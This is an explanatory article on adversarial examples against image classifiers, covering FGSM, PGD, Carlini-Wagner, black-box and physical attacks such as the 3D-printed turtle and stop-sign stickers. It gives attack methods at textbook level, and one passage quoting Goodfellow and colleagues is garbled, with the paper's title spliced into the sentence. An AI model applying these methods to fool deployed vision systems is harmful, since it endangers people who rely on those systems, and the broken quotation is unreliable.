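# Adversarial examples: what they reveal about image classifiers, and how training on them changes what networks learn

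## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph, the model is a neural network that names the object in it, and the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. The network might label the original "dog" and the altered copy "airplane". Researchers first showed this for deep networks in 2013. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still judged neural networks to be far less robust than human vision.

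### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers. A 32-by-32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and programmers usually divide the values by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. The image, x, is a point in a space of D = 3,072 dimensions, and two images are close together when their numbers nearly match.

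A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a probability for each possible class, such as 0.90 for "cat" and 0.06 for "dog". The probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. In a neural network, this function contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means finding good values for them. For each training image, the training program computes a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is about 0.1 when the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.90, and about 4.6 when it assigns "cat" only 0.01.

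Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, then repeats with other images.

The same calculus also applies to the input. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Each step uphill along this gradient changes the image and makes the network's answer worse. Most methods for making adversarial images use some version of this procedure.

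### The definition

Take an image x whose correct class is c\*, and a perturbation δ, which is a list of D changes, one for each pixel value. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if it meets two conditions, which Salvatore and colleagues write as:

arg max over c of p(c | x + δ) ≠ c\*  and  ‖δ‖p ≤ ε

The first condition is that the network's most probable class for the altered image is incorrect. The second is that the size of the perturbation stays within a budget, ε. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1, or x + δ would not be an image.

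The symbol ‖δ‖p stands for a norm, a rule for turning a list of changes into one size. Two norms matter most here:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change in the list, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. Under an ℓ∞ budget every pixel value may move, but none by more than ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, ‖δ‖2 = √(Σ δᵢ²). An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can spend it on a few large changes or on many tiny ones.

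A common ℓ∞ budget for small images is 8/255. Under this budget, a red value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. But an attacker can choose the direction of each change and shift all 3,072 values at once, so the ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation can reach 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. If pixel values must be whole numbers, each has up to 17 permitted settings, so the budget allows as many as 17³⁰⁷² versions of a single image, a number with about 3,780 digits.

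The definition depends on the assumption that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows, because neither condition involves human judgment. This assumption is reasonable at 8/255 but becomes less so as ε grows.

The budget is one part of a threat model, the statement of what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Another part is the goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong class, and a targeted attack only if it gives one particular wrong class of the attacker's choosing. (Readers of the older security literature should beware: Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call these "error-generic" and "error-specific", and keep "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.)

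Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Such an attacker can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and at most can submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Few real attackers have white-box access, but researchers assume it because they want to know how a system performs in the worst case, and because a defence that relies on the attacker's ignorance may fail when the attacker learns more. The term "black-box" can also overstate that ignorance, since, as Biggio and Roli point out, anyone attacking an image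 classifier at least knows that its inputs are pixels and roughly what kind of pictures it was trained on.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the usual datasets

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. True robustness is the share of test images for which the network correctly classifies both the image itself and every other image within the budget around it.

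Checking all 17³⁰⁷² pictures is impossible, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and report robust accuracy as the fraction of images for which every attack fails. This figure can only err by being too high, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed.

Most of the numbers in this field come from two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including cats, dogs, airplanes and trucks. It is small enough for researchers to train many networks on it. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, as in the example above. ImageNet, in its common form, has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks usually receive them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values per image, and the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

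A network can have high clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard network, trained only on unaltered images, on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 94.78%, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks commonly used as a test in the field.

### Evasion before deep learning

Spammers were doing something similar years before anyone tried it on photographs. An early spam filter was typically a linear classifier, which gave each word a weight and blocked a message if the sum of its words' weights was too high. Biggio and Roli recount that Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon after, showed that a spammer could beat such a filter and keep the message readable with a few well-chosen edits, misspelling words with high "spam" weights or adding words typical of honest mail.

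Many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They attributed this to the detector's complicated nonlinear transformation, which seemed hard to invert. Biggio and Roli instead think the attack mostly failed because it suited linear classifiers, and nobody had yet designed one for nonlinear classifiers.

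*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input. The algorithm changed a malicious sample slightly in the direction that made it look more legitimate to the classifier, pulled it back if it had moved beyond a maximum distance from the original, and repeated. In a demonstration on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, it altered a "3" until a linear classifier read it as a "7", although the result barely resembled a 7 to a person.

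The main experiment tested detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Since deleting content can break a file, Biggio and colleagues allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear detector. Attacks worked nearly as well when the attacker could not inspect the detector and instead trained a substitute on only 100 files, with labels obtained by querying the real detector.

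Small neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool in these tests because their scores hardly changed over large regions. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stalled. When the researchers added a term that drew the search towards known legitimate files, many more attacks succeeded. The stalled search had been mistaken for resistance to attack, and the same confusion arose later with defences of image classifiers.

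### The discovery in deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported adversarial examples for deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013). According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to visualise what deep networks had learned, not to study security, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected the search to alter the background, or the shape and look of the object, but the changes it found were almost imperceptible.

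Their search was white-box and targeted. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they wanted the smallest perturbation r, in ℓ2 length, for which the network would label x + r as l. That problem is hard to solve directly, so they solved an easier one, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives in essentially this form:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1

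The second term falls as the network becomes more confident in the wrong label, and the first term grows with the size of the perturbation, weighted by the constant c. If c is too high, the image hardly changes and keeps its old label, while if c is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues tried a range of values for c, running L-BFGS for each one. L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimiser that uses gradients and estimates curvature from how they change between steps. Because a network's loss surface has many local minima, the method finds a small perturbation but not necessarily the smallest. It was also slow, and faster gradient methods such as FGSM and PGD have since largely replaced it.

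"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported searches for adversarial examples on three kinds of network: AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012; QuocNet, a very large Google network that learned its features from unlabelled YouTube images; and a set of small networks for MNIST digits. The search worked on all of them. Some of the MNIST networks had no hidden layers, so depth could not be the whole cause.

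Szegedy and colleagues also tested adversarial digits made for one MNIST network on others that differed in architecture or training settings. Many of the digits fooled those networks too, an effect researchers call transfer, though the rate varied a good deal from pair to pair. In a second experiment, they split the training digits into two halves with no images in common and trained networks on each half. Adversarial digits made for a network trained on one half still fooled some networks trained on the other, though considerably less often. Both experiments used small, non-convolutional networks on handwritten digits, whereas AlexNet and most later image classifiers of that decade were convolutional. The results are therefore good evidence that transfer happens but weak evidence of how often it happens with photographs.

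Adversarial examples were a surprise because people had assumed that classifiers that got nearly all their test images right would also behave sensibly on images very close to those. A tiny change to a photograph of a dog leaves a photograph of a dog, so a model that had learned to recognise dogs should give nearly the same answer for both. Many older methods assume this kind of smoothness, but Szegedy and colleagues found that it fails for deep networks. They suggested that adversarial examples almost never appear in a test set, which would explain how a network could score so well and still have them next to nearly every image.

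Some adversarial examples that fooled one network also fooled a second network with different random starting weights and different training images. This transfer made the failures harder to dismiss as accidents of one network's weights or training images, because such accidents should have differed between the two networks. The shared failures must have come from something in the data or in the way networks learn from it.

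### A weakness, and a clue

People have read these results in two ways ever since. Security researchers treat an adversarial example as an attack. NIST classifies it as evasion, a breach of a system's integrity at the time of use. Such an attack does not have to be invisible. A spammer, for example, does not mind if the recipient notices odd words, as long as the message arrives. Biggio and Roli therefore call it a misconception that adversarial perturbations should be as small as possible. The smallest perturbation that causes an error measures how sensitive a model is. A security test should instead let the attacker use the largest perturbation allowed to cause a confident error, and should measure how accuracy falls as that limit increases.

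The other reading treats the same images as evidence about what a network has learned. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a year after the discovery, drew a blunt conclusion from it: even classifiers with excellent test scores are *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014)

 argued, "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". That goes somewhat further than the experiments do. They show that networks respond to something people do not, but they leave open what it is, and whether it is noise or a real pattern that human eyes miss. Salvatore and colleagues take up this second reading in the vocabulary of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They call adversarial examples a warm-up problem, a case of misalignment at the level of perception that has stayed unsolved for over a decade.

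## How is an adversarial image computed?

The L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues needed many passes through the network for every image. A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy replaced it with a single step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They derived the step from an argument about the simplest kind of classifier, one with no hidden layers.

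### The linear argument

Suppose a classifier computes one score from an image, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where wᵢ is the weight on pixel value xᵢ, and answers "cat" when the score is high enough. If an attacker adds a perturbation δ, the score becomes

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

The attacker who wants to raise the score therefore has to make w·δ as large as possible without moving any pixel value by more than ε. Each pixel value makes its own separate contribution, wᵢδᵢ, so the attacker can choose the changes one at a time. The best choice is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative, and either way the contribution is ε|wᵢ|. Over the whole image:

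δ = ε·sign(w), which shifts the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. An attacker who wants to lower the score reverses every sign.

Suppose an ImageNet picture has n = 150,528 values, every weight has the same magnitude m, and ε is 0.007. Each value then contributes 0.007m, so the total shift is 0.007 × 150,528 × m, or about 1,054m. If the attacker instead chose the direction of each change by coin toss, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) would be only 0.007 × √150,528 × m, or about 2.7m.

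Both perturbations move every value by exactly 0.007, but the first has √n ≈ 388 times the effect. This is why a classifier can classify an image correctly despite ordinary noise and still fail on a chosen pattern of the same strength. The ratio grows with the size of the image, and is only 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST digit.

The formula is exact for a linear classifier, and Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. This ε is large, but people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. The perturbation, when printed as an image, did not look like anything that distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

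### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image its loss is roughly linear, and the gradient supplies the weights:

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + δ·∇ₓloss(x)

The gradient now plays the part of w, and the same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓloss(x))

The attacker needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

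The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007 altered the photograph, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person. On the scale of GoogLeNet's inputs, 0.007 corresponds to a change of about one brightness level out of the 256 in an ordinary image file.

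FGSM also did well on small images. At ε = 0.25, one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that on ImageNet, FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. In a linear model, a budget sixteen times as large would shift the output sixteen times as far, but here it added only about six percentage points of error. The gradient at the original image evidently predicts the loss poorly further away.

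Goodfellow and colleagues took FGSM's success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on that explanation, though not on the method's effectiveness, because it found more non-linearity along FGSM directions than along random ones.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The natural remedy for an out-of-date gradient is to take a small step and compute it again. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

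1. Start from a random point within the budget, so that each pixel value differs from the original by some random amount between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region: wherever a value has moved more than ε from the original, reset it to the limit. Keep all values between 0 and 1 as well.
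5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓloss(xₜ)))

Despite its name, the method performs gradient ascent on the loss, which is the same as gradient descent on the negative of the loss. FGSM is the case with one step of size ε and no random start.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked images during training with ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Under that budget, a red value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and its gradient entry is positive, the first step takes it to 127. A second step would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. By then every other value in the picture has moved as well, and the gradient entry for this one may have changed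 sign. If it has, the next step brings the value back to 126. FGSM would have moved the value to 112 or 128 in a single step.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared one-step and iterative attacks on Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. Each attack had to make the classifier output a specific wrong class, chosen at random from ImageNet's thousand classes, and could use whatever ε it needed. The one-step method succeeded on 2% of images and an iterative version on 99%. When any wrong class would do, both methods succeeded every time.

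Taking more steps also strengthens attacks on networks trained to resist them. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and then attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Repeated random starts also help the attacker. Accuracy on their robust MNIST network was 93.2% under a single 40-step run, but 89.3% when the attacker made twenty 100-step runs on each digit and counted a success in any of them.

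*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as arguably the most widely used first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients.

### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the budget in advance and push the loss as high as they can within it. Carlini and Wagner asked instead how small a perturbation could be and still make the network give a chosen wrong class t. Szegedy and colleagues had asked the same thing, but Carlini and Wagner found a much better function to minimise:

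minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( [highest Z(x′)ᵢ among classes i ≠ t] − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The Z values are the logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. With κ set to 0, f measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes. Once the target's logit matches that one, f is zero, and only shrinking the perturbation can reduce the total further. A higher κ requires the target's logit to exceed the others by a margin. This takes a larger perturbation but produces a more confident error, which Carlini and Wagner found could transfer to a network with a defence.

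They compared seven candidates for f, and the worst needed perturbations about three times as large as the best. Some of the others worked poorly because their slope varied too much. One had an average slope of about a millionth near the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search was then far too large later on, and the search no longer kept the perturbation small. Differences between logits change more evenly, so a single c can work throughout.

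The attack tries twenty values of c by binary search, looking for the smallest that succeeds, and runs up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each. It keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimising v, which can be any real number.

All this made the attack roughly ten to a hundred times slower than most of its predecessors, though it still took minutes at most per image. The perturbations were tiny. On Inception v3, the average ℓ2 length needed to reach any wrong class was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, an earlier attack with the same aim. Changing about 6,700 of the picture's 268,203 values by one brightness level each would give a perturbation of length 0.32. Rounding to whole pixel values can undo changes this small, so Carlini and Wagner rounded the images before counting successes.

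A fixed-budget attack tests whether each image can be misclassified at one value of ε. A minimum-norm attack, such as Carlini-Wagner, searches for the smallest successful perturbation for each image, and the sizes of these perturbations give robust accuracy at any budget. If the smallest successful ℓ∞ perturbations for three images are 3/255, 6/255 and 12/255, robust accuracy on those three is two-thirds at a budget of 4/255 and one-third at 8/255.

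Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for reporting this whole curve because two networks' curves can cross, so which network is better may depend on the budget. Using a fixed budget remains more common, partly because it takes less computation and gives a single number to compare.

### Attacks without gradients

All of these methods need the network's weights. An attacker who can only submit images and see its answers has two main options: build a substitute network and attack that, or estimate the gradient from the answers.

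Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, took the first route against a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted for them. They could see only the label that it gave to each image. In one version they began with 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They asked the classifier to label these digits and trained a small network of their own on the answers. Then they altered each digit slightly in the direction that their network's output was most sensitive to, asked for labels for the new images, and trained again. Six rounds of doubling brought the training set to 6,400 images. (Random noise images had proved useless as queries.)

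The resulting substitute classified only 67% of digits correctly, compared with 95% for the hosted classifier, but 78.72% of the FGSM images made for it at ε = 0.3 fooled the hosted classifier. For a substitute that started from 150 real MNIST digits, the rate was 84.24%. Papernot and colleagues found that the substitute's gradients correlated with the target's, which the attack needs, and that the substitute's accuracy mattered much less. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports misclassification rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google, after only 800 queries to the target.

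Those were easy conditions, with simple tasks, generous budgets and any wrong answer counting as success. Transfer is less dependable when the attacker wants a particular wrong class, and for such cases Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient directly. The obvious way to do so is to nudge one pixel value at a time and see how the output changes, but on Inception v3 that would take more than 268,000 queries for a single gradient. They used random patterns instead. For each pattern u, they queried the image with a little of u added and again with the same amount subtracted. If the target class was more probable in the first case, u pointed at least partly in the right direction. Averaging over n patterns, each weighted by the difference it made, gives an estimate of the gradient:

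g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) Σ uᵢ·[P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)]

where P is the probability of the target class and σ sets how much of each pattern to add. The attacker then runs PGD with g in place of the true gradient. At ε = 0.05, about 13/255, this produced the chosen wrong class for 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries.

When the classifier returns only its top label, the attacker has no probability to measure. Ilyas and colleagues instead added random noise to copies of the current image and counted how many still received the target label. They also ran the search in reverse, starting from a picture of the target class and gradually making it more like the original while keeping the target label. This worked for 90% of images but took a median of 2.7 million queries. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that one commercial service charged at the time, the attack would cost about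 $6,500 per image, compared with about $28 for the attack that uses probabilities.

*Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (2019) described gradient estimation as more effective than using a substitute model. But once an attacker has built a substitute, each new adversarial image needs no further queries.

### One pattern for most images

Each perturbation described so far is computed for a single image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that searches for one pattern v, within a fixed size limit, that changes a network's label for most images when added to them. The algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training images one by one. If an image with v added still has its old label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would push it into another class, adds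 that change to v, and trims v back to the size limit. It makes repeated passes through the set until v fools a large enough share of the images.

They used 10,000 training images to compute one such pattern for each of six ImageNet networks, changing each pixel value by at most 10/255, and tested each pattern on 50,000 images not used to compute it. The patterns changed the label on 77.8% (VGG-19) to 93.7% (VGG-F) of these images, and on 84.0% for ResNet-152, the deepest of the six networks. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed GoogLeNet's label on more than 30% of new images. These rates are not quite error rates, because they include label changes on images the network had already misclassified.

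The patterns also transferred. A pattern made for one network changed between 39% and 74% of another network's labels. They tended to drive images towards a handful of dominant labels, whatever the picture showed. An attacker with such a pattern needs neither the weights nor any queries when the time comes to use it, only the ability to add the same faint texture to each picture. (Printed patterns and altered objects are a harder case, since a camera also changes what reaches the network.)

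### What success and failure prove

Anyone can check a successful attack by measuring the perturbation and running the altered image through the network. One success proves that the network is not robust on that image at that perturbation budget, regardless of how the attacker found the perturbation. This check cannot confirm that the picture still shows the same thing. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 and estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10% of them. The study was small, and the images came from attacks on an unusually robust network.

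An attack can fail even when an adversarial image exists within the budget, because a twenty-step PGD run tries only about twenty of the images the budget allows. Similarly, a minimum-norm attack may miss the smallest perturbation, so the distance it reports is only an upper limit on the true minimum.

Mądry and colleagues found some reason to take it seriously when PGD fails to find an adversarial image. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many local maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that there could be isolated, much higher maxima that such attacks rarely find.

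Failed transfer attacks are even weaker evidence of robustness. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 50.0% accuracy under seven-step PGD kept 64.2% when the attacker used the same attack to compute the images on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy had been trained only on unaltered images. Anyone who tried only the last attack would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

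Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, illustrates the danger. In its inventors' tests, it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then fooled the defended network on every image they tried. The adversarial examples still existed, but the older attacks couldn't find them because the gradients they relied on had become so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

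Carlini and Wagner point out that ruling out such hidden examples requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget works, which is far harder to obtain than a failed attack. Scionis and colleagues note that without a proof, high robust accuracy under AutoAttack may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack.

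## Which failures of image classifiers did the attacks expose?

A faint perturbation can make a classifier mislabel a picture it had just classified correctly. Researchers soon tried other kinds of alteration, and some made images without starting from a photograph. They found several different failures, some of which occur without an attacker.

### Confidence in meaningless images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested whether a network would assign a class a high probability without being shown anything recognisable. They generated images from scratch with an evolutionary algorithm. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, their program stored the image to which AlexNet had so far given the highest probability of belonging to that class. At each step it copied a stored image, randomly changed the copy and ran it through AlexNet. The copy then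 replaced the stored image for any class in which it scored higher. The search used only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients.

In one version each pixel mutated separately, and the images looked like television static. Their median confidence after 20,000 generations was 21.59%, though static for 45 of the classes reached 99% or more. In the other version a small evolving formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. These images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about as high as AlexNet's confidence in natural photographs. People could not tell what most of them were supposed to show.

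The patterns did share features with the objects the network labeled them as. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and when the researchers erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had evidently counted as evidence even where no real object has so many. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects.

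Their main explanation for the high confidence is that p(c | x) compares the classes with one another and does not measure whether x looks like a photograph. A classifier divides the whole space of images among its classes, so each class may cover a region much larger than the part its training photographs occupy. An image deep inside that region can get a confident label without resembling the training photographs. A model that also estimated p(x), the probability of the image itself, could discount such labels, but in 2014 no such model worked well at ImageNet's scale.

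When Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images to ImageNet as a 1,001st class and retrained the network, its median confidence on newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the network had learned to spot a style of image, so it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made with the same kind of formula, into the fooling class. On MNIST, fifteen rounds of retraining gave no protection.

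### Rotations and shifts

Tilted and off-centre objects appear in front of cameras more often than static or evolved patterns. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Each change is defined by one angle and two shifts, so they could try a grid of 31 angles and 5 × 5 shifts, or 775 versions of each image. The table gives the accuracy of standard networks on unaltered images, on one random version of each, and on the worst of several versions.

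| Dataset | Unaltered | One random version | Worst of 10 random versions | Worst of the 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

An ordinary test on tilted pictures would have found the losses in the "one random version" column, which are already large for CIFAR-10. Finding the further losses requires a search, though trying ten random versions of each image takes very little computation. The last column is strict because it counts an image as a failure if the network misreads even one of its 775 versions. Most images had only a few versions that fooled the network, but for a significant fraction of images, at least a fifth of the versions did.

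Image classifiers can fail on rotated images even when no part of the picture is missing. Rotation normally pushes an image's corners out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

Gradient attacks were much worse than grid search at finding rotations and shifts that fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10, 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on the angle and the two shifts lowered accuracy only to 62.69%, while grid search lowered it to 2.80%. The loss has many local maxima as the angle and position vary, and the gradient search gets stuck on them.

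More varied training data partly helped. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the training images, worst-case accuracy rose to 58.90% on CIFAR-10 but only to 32.90% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each image raised it further, to 69.17% and 52.76%. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations gained almost nothing, scoring 6.02%, and its MNIST counterpart scored 1.20%, well below the standard MNIST network. A tilted photograph looks much the same to a person but is very far from the original in ℓ∞ distance, so an ℓ∞ budget includes only a small share of the images people would call similar.

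### Printed pictures and solid objects

In the physical world, an attacker can usually change only what is in front of the camera. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight on, and classified the cropped photographs with Inception v3. They used 102 randomly chosen pictures for each attack. The network classified 79.8% of the photographed clean prints correctly. With FGSM at 16/255, it classified 36.4% of the photographed prints correctly, almost the same as the 36.3% for the same adversarial images before printing.

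The attack that fooled the network more often on digital files fooled it less often on photographs of printed images. This iterative attack, which aimed for the class the network rated least likely, cut accuracy to 1.0% on the files, but accuracy on the photographs was 60.0%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography tend to destroy. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the test with six pictures and found that printing destroyed the perturbations from both ordinary FGSM and ordinary PGD. Attacks that computed the loss from the network's outputs on photographed prints did far better, and in many cases accuracy fell to zero. Six pictures are too few to show how often ordinary perturbations survive printing, but an attacker who accounts for the camera clearly has an advantage.

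Even the prints that worked had an easy test. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that they seemed to work only from directly in front, with small variations in lighting, distance and angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, overcame this by building the variation into the search. Where an ordinary attack raises the probability of the target class for one image, theirs raises the average over many random transformations t:

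maximise, over x′, the average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

For a flat picture, t might rotate, shrink or darken the image. For a solid object, x′ is the pattern of colours on its surface, and t renders the object from a random viewpoint under random lighting. The second term keeps the altered object looking like the original, and λ sets its weight. At each step the program draws new transformations and follows the gradient averaged over them.

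"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern designed to make Inception v3 classify it as a rifle. Of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, the network classified 82 as a rifle, 16 as another wrong class and 2 as a turtle. A baseball designed to be classified as espresso was classified that way in 59% of photographs. The network recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Two objects are a small sample, but in simulation, 200 combinations of object and target class produced the target class from 83.4% of viewpoints on average. These failures therefore do not depend on one exact set of pixel values, since a single surface pattern can mislead the network across a wide range of views.

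In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their method resembled that of Athalye and colleagues, but it also used photographs of real signs taken under varied conditions, confined the changes to sticker-shaped areas, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. A road-sign classifier classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in a stationary test, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a phone camera in a moving car.

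This result is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers had trained the classifier on 17 kinds of sign and had full access to its weights. They cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, and a person drove the car with no input from the classifier. With rougher, partly random crops, the targeted success rate averaged 70%. A self-driving car also needs an object detector to find the sign in the scene. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that Lu and others had failed to fool the detectors of the time with altered road signs, but report that an improved version of their own attack later fooled a detector called YOLO.

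An attacker who does not need to be subtle need not tailor the attack to a particular object or scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed a round sticker that makes classifiers label images "toaster". They placed it at random positions, sizes and angles on many photographs and adjusted its pixels, with no limit on the changes, to raise the average probability of that class. VGG16, an ImageNet network, classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

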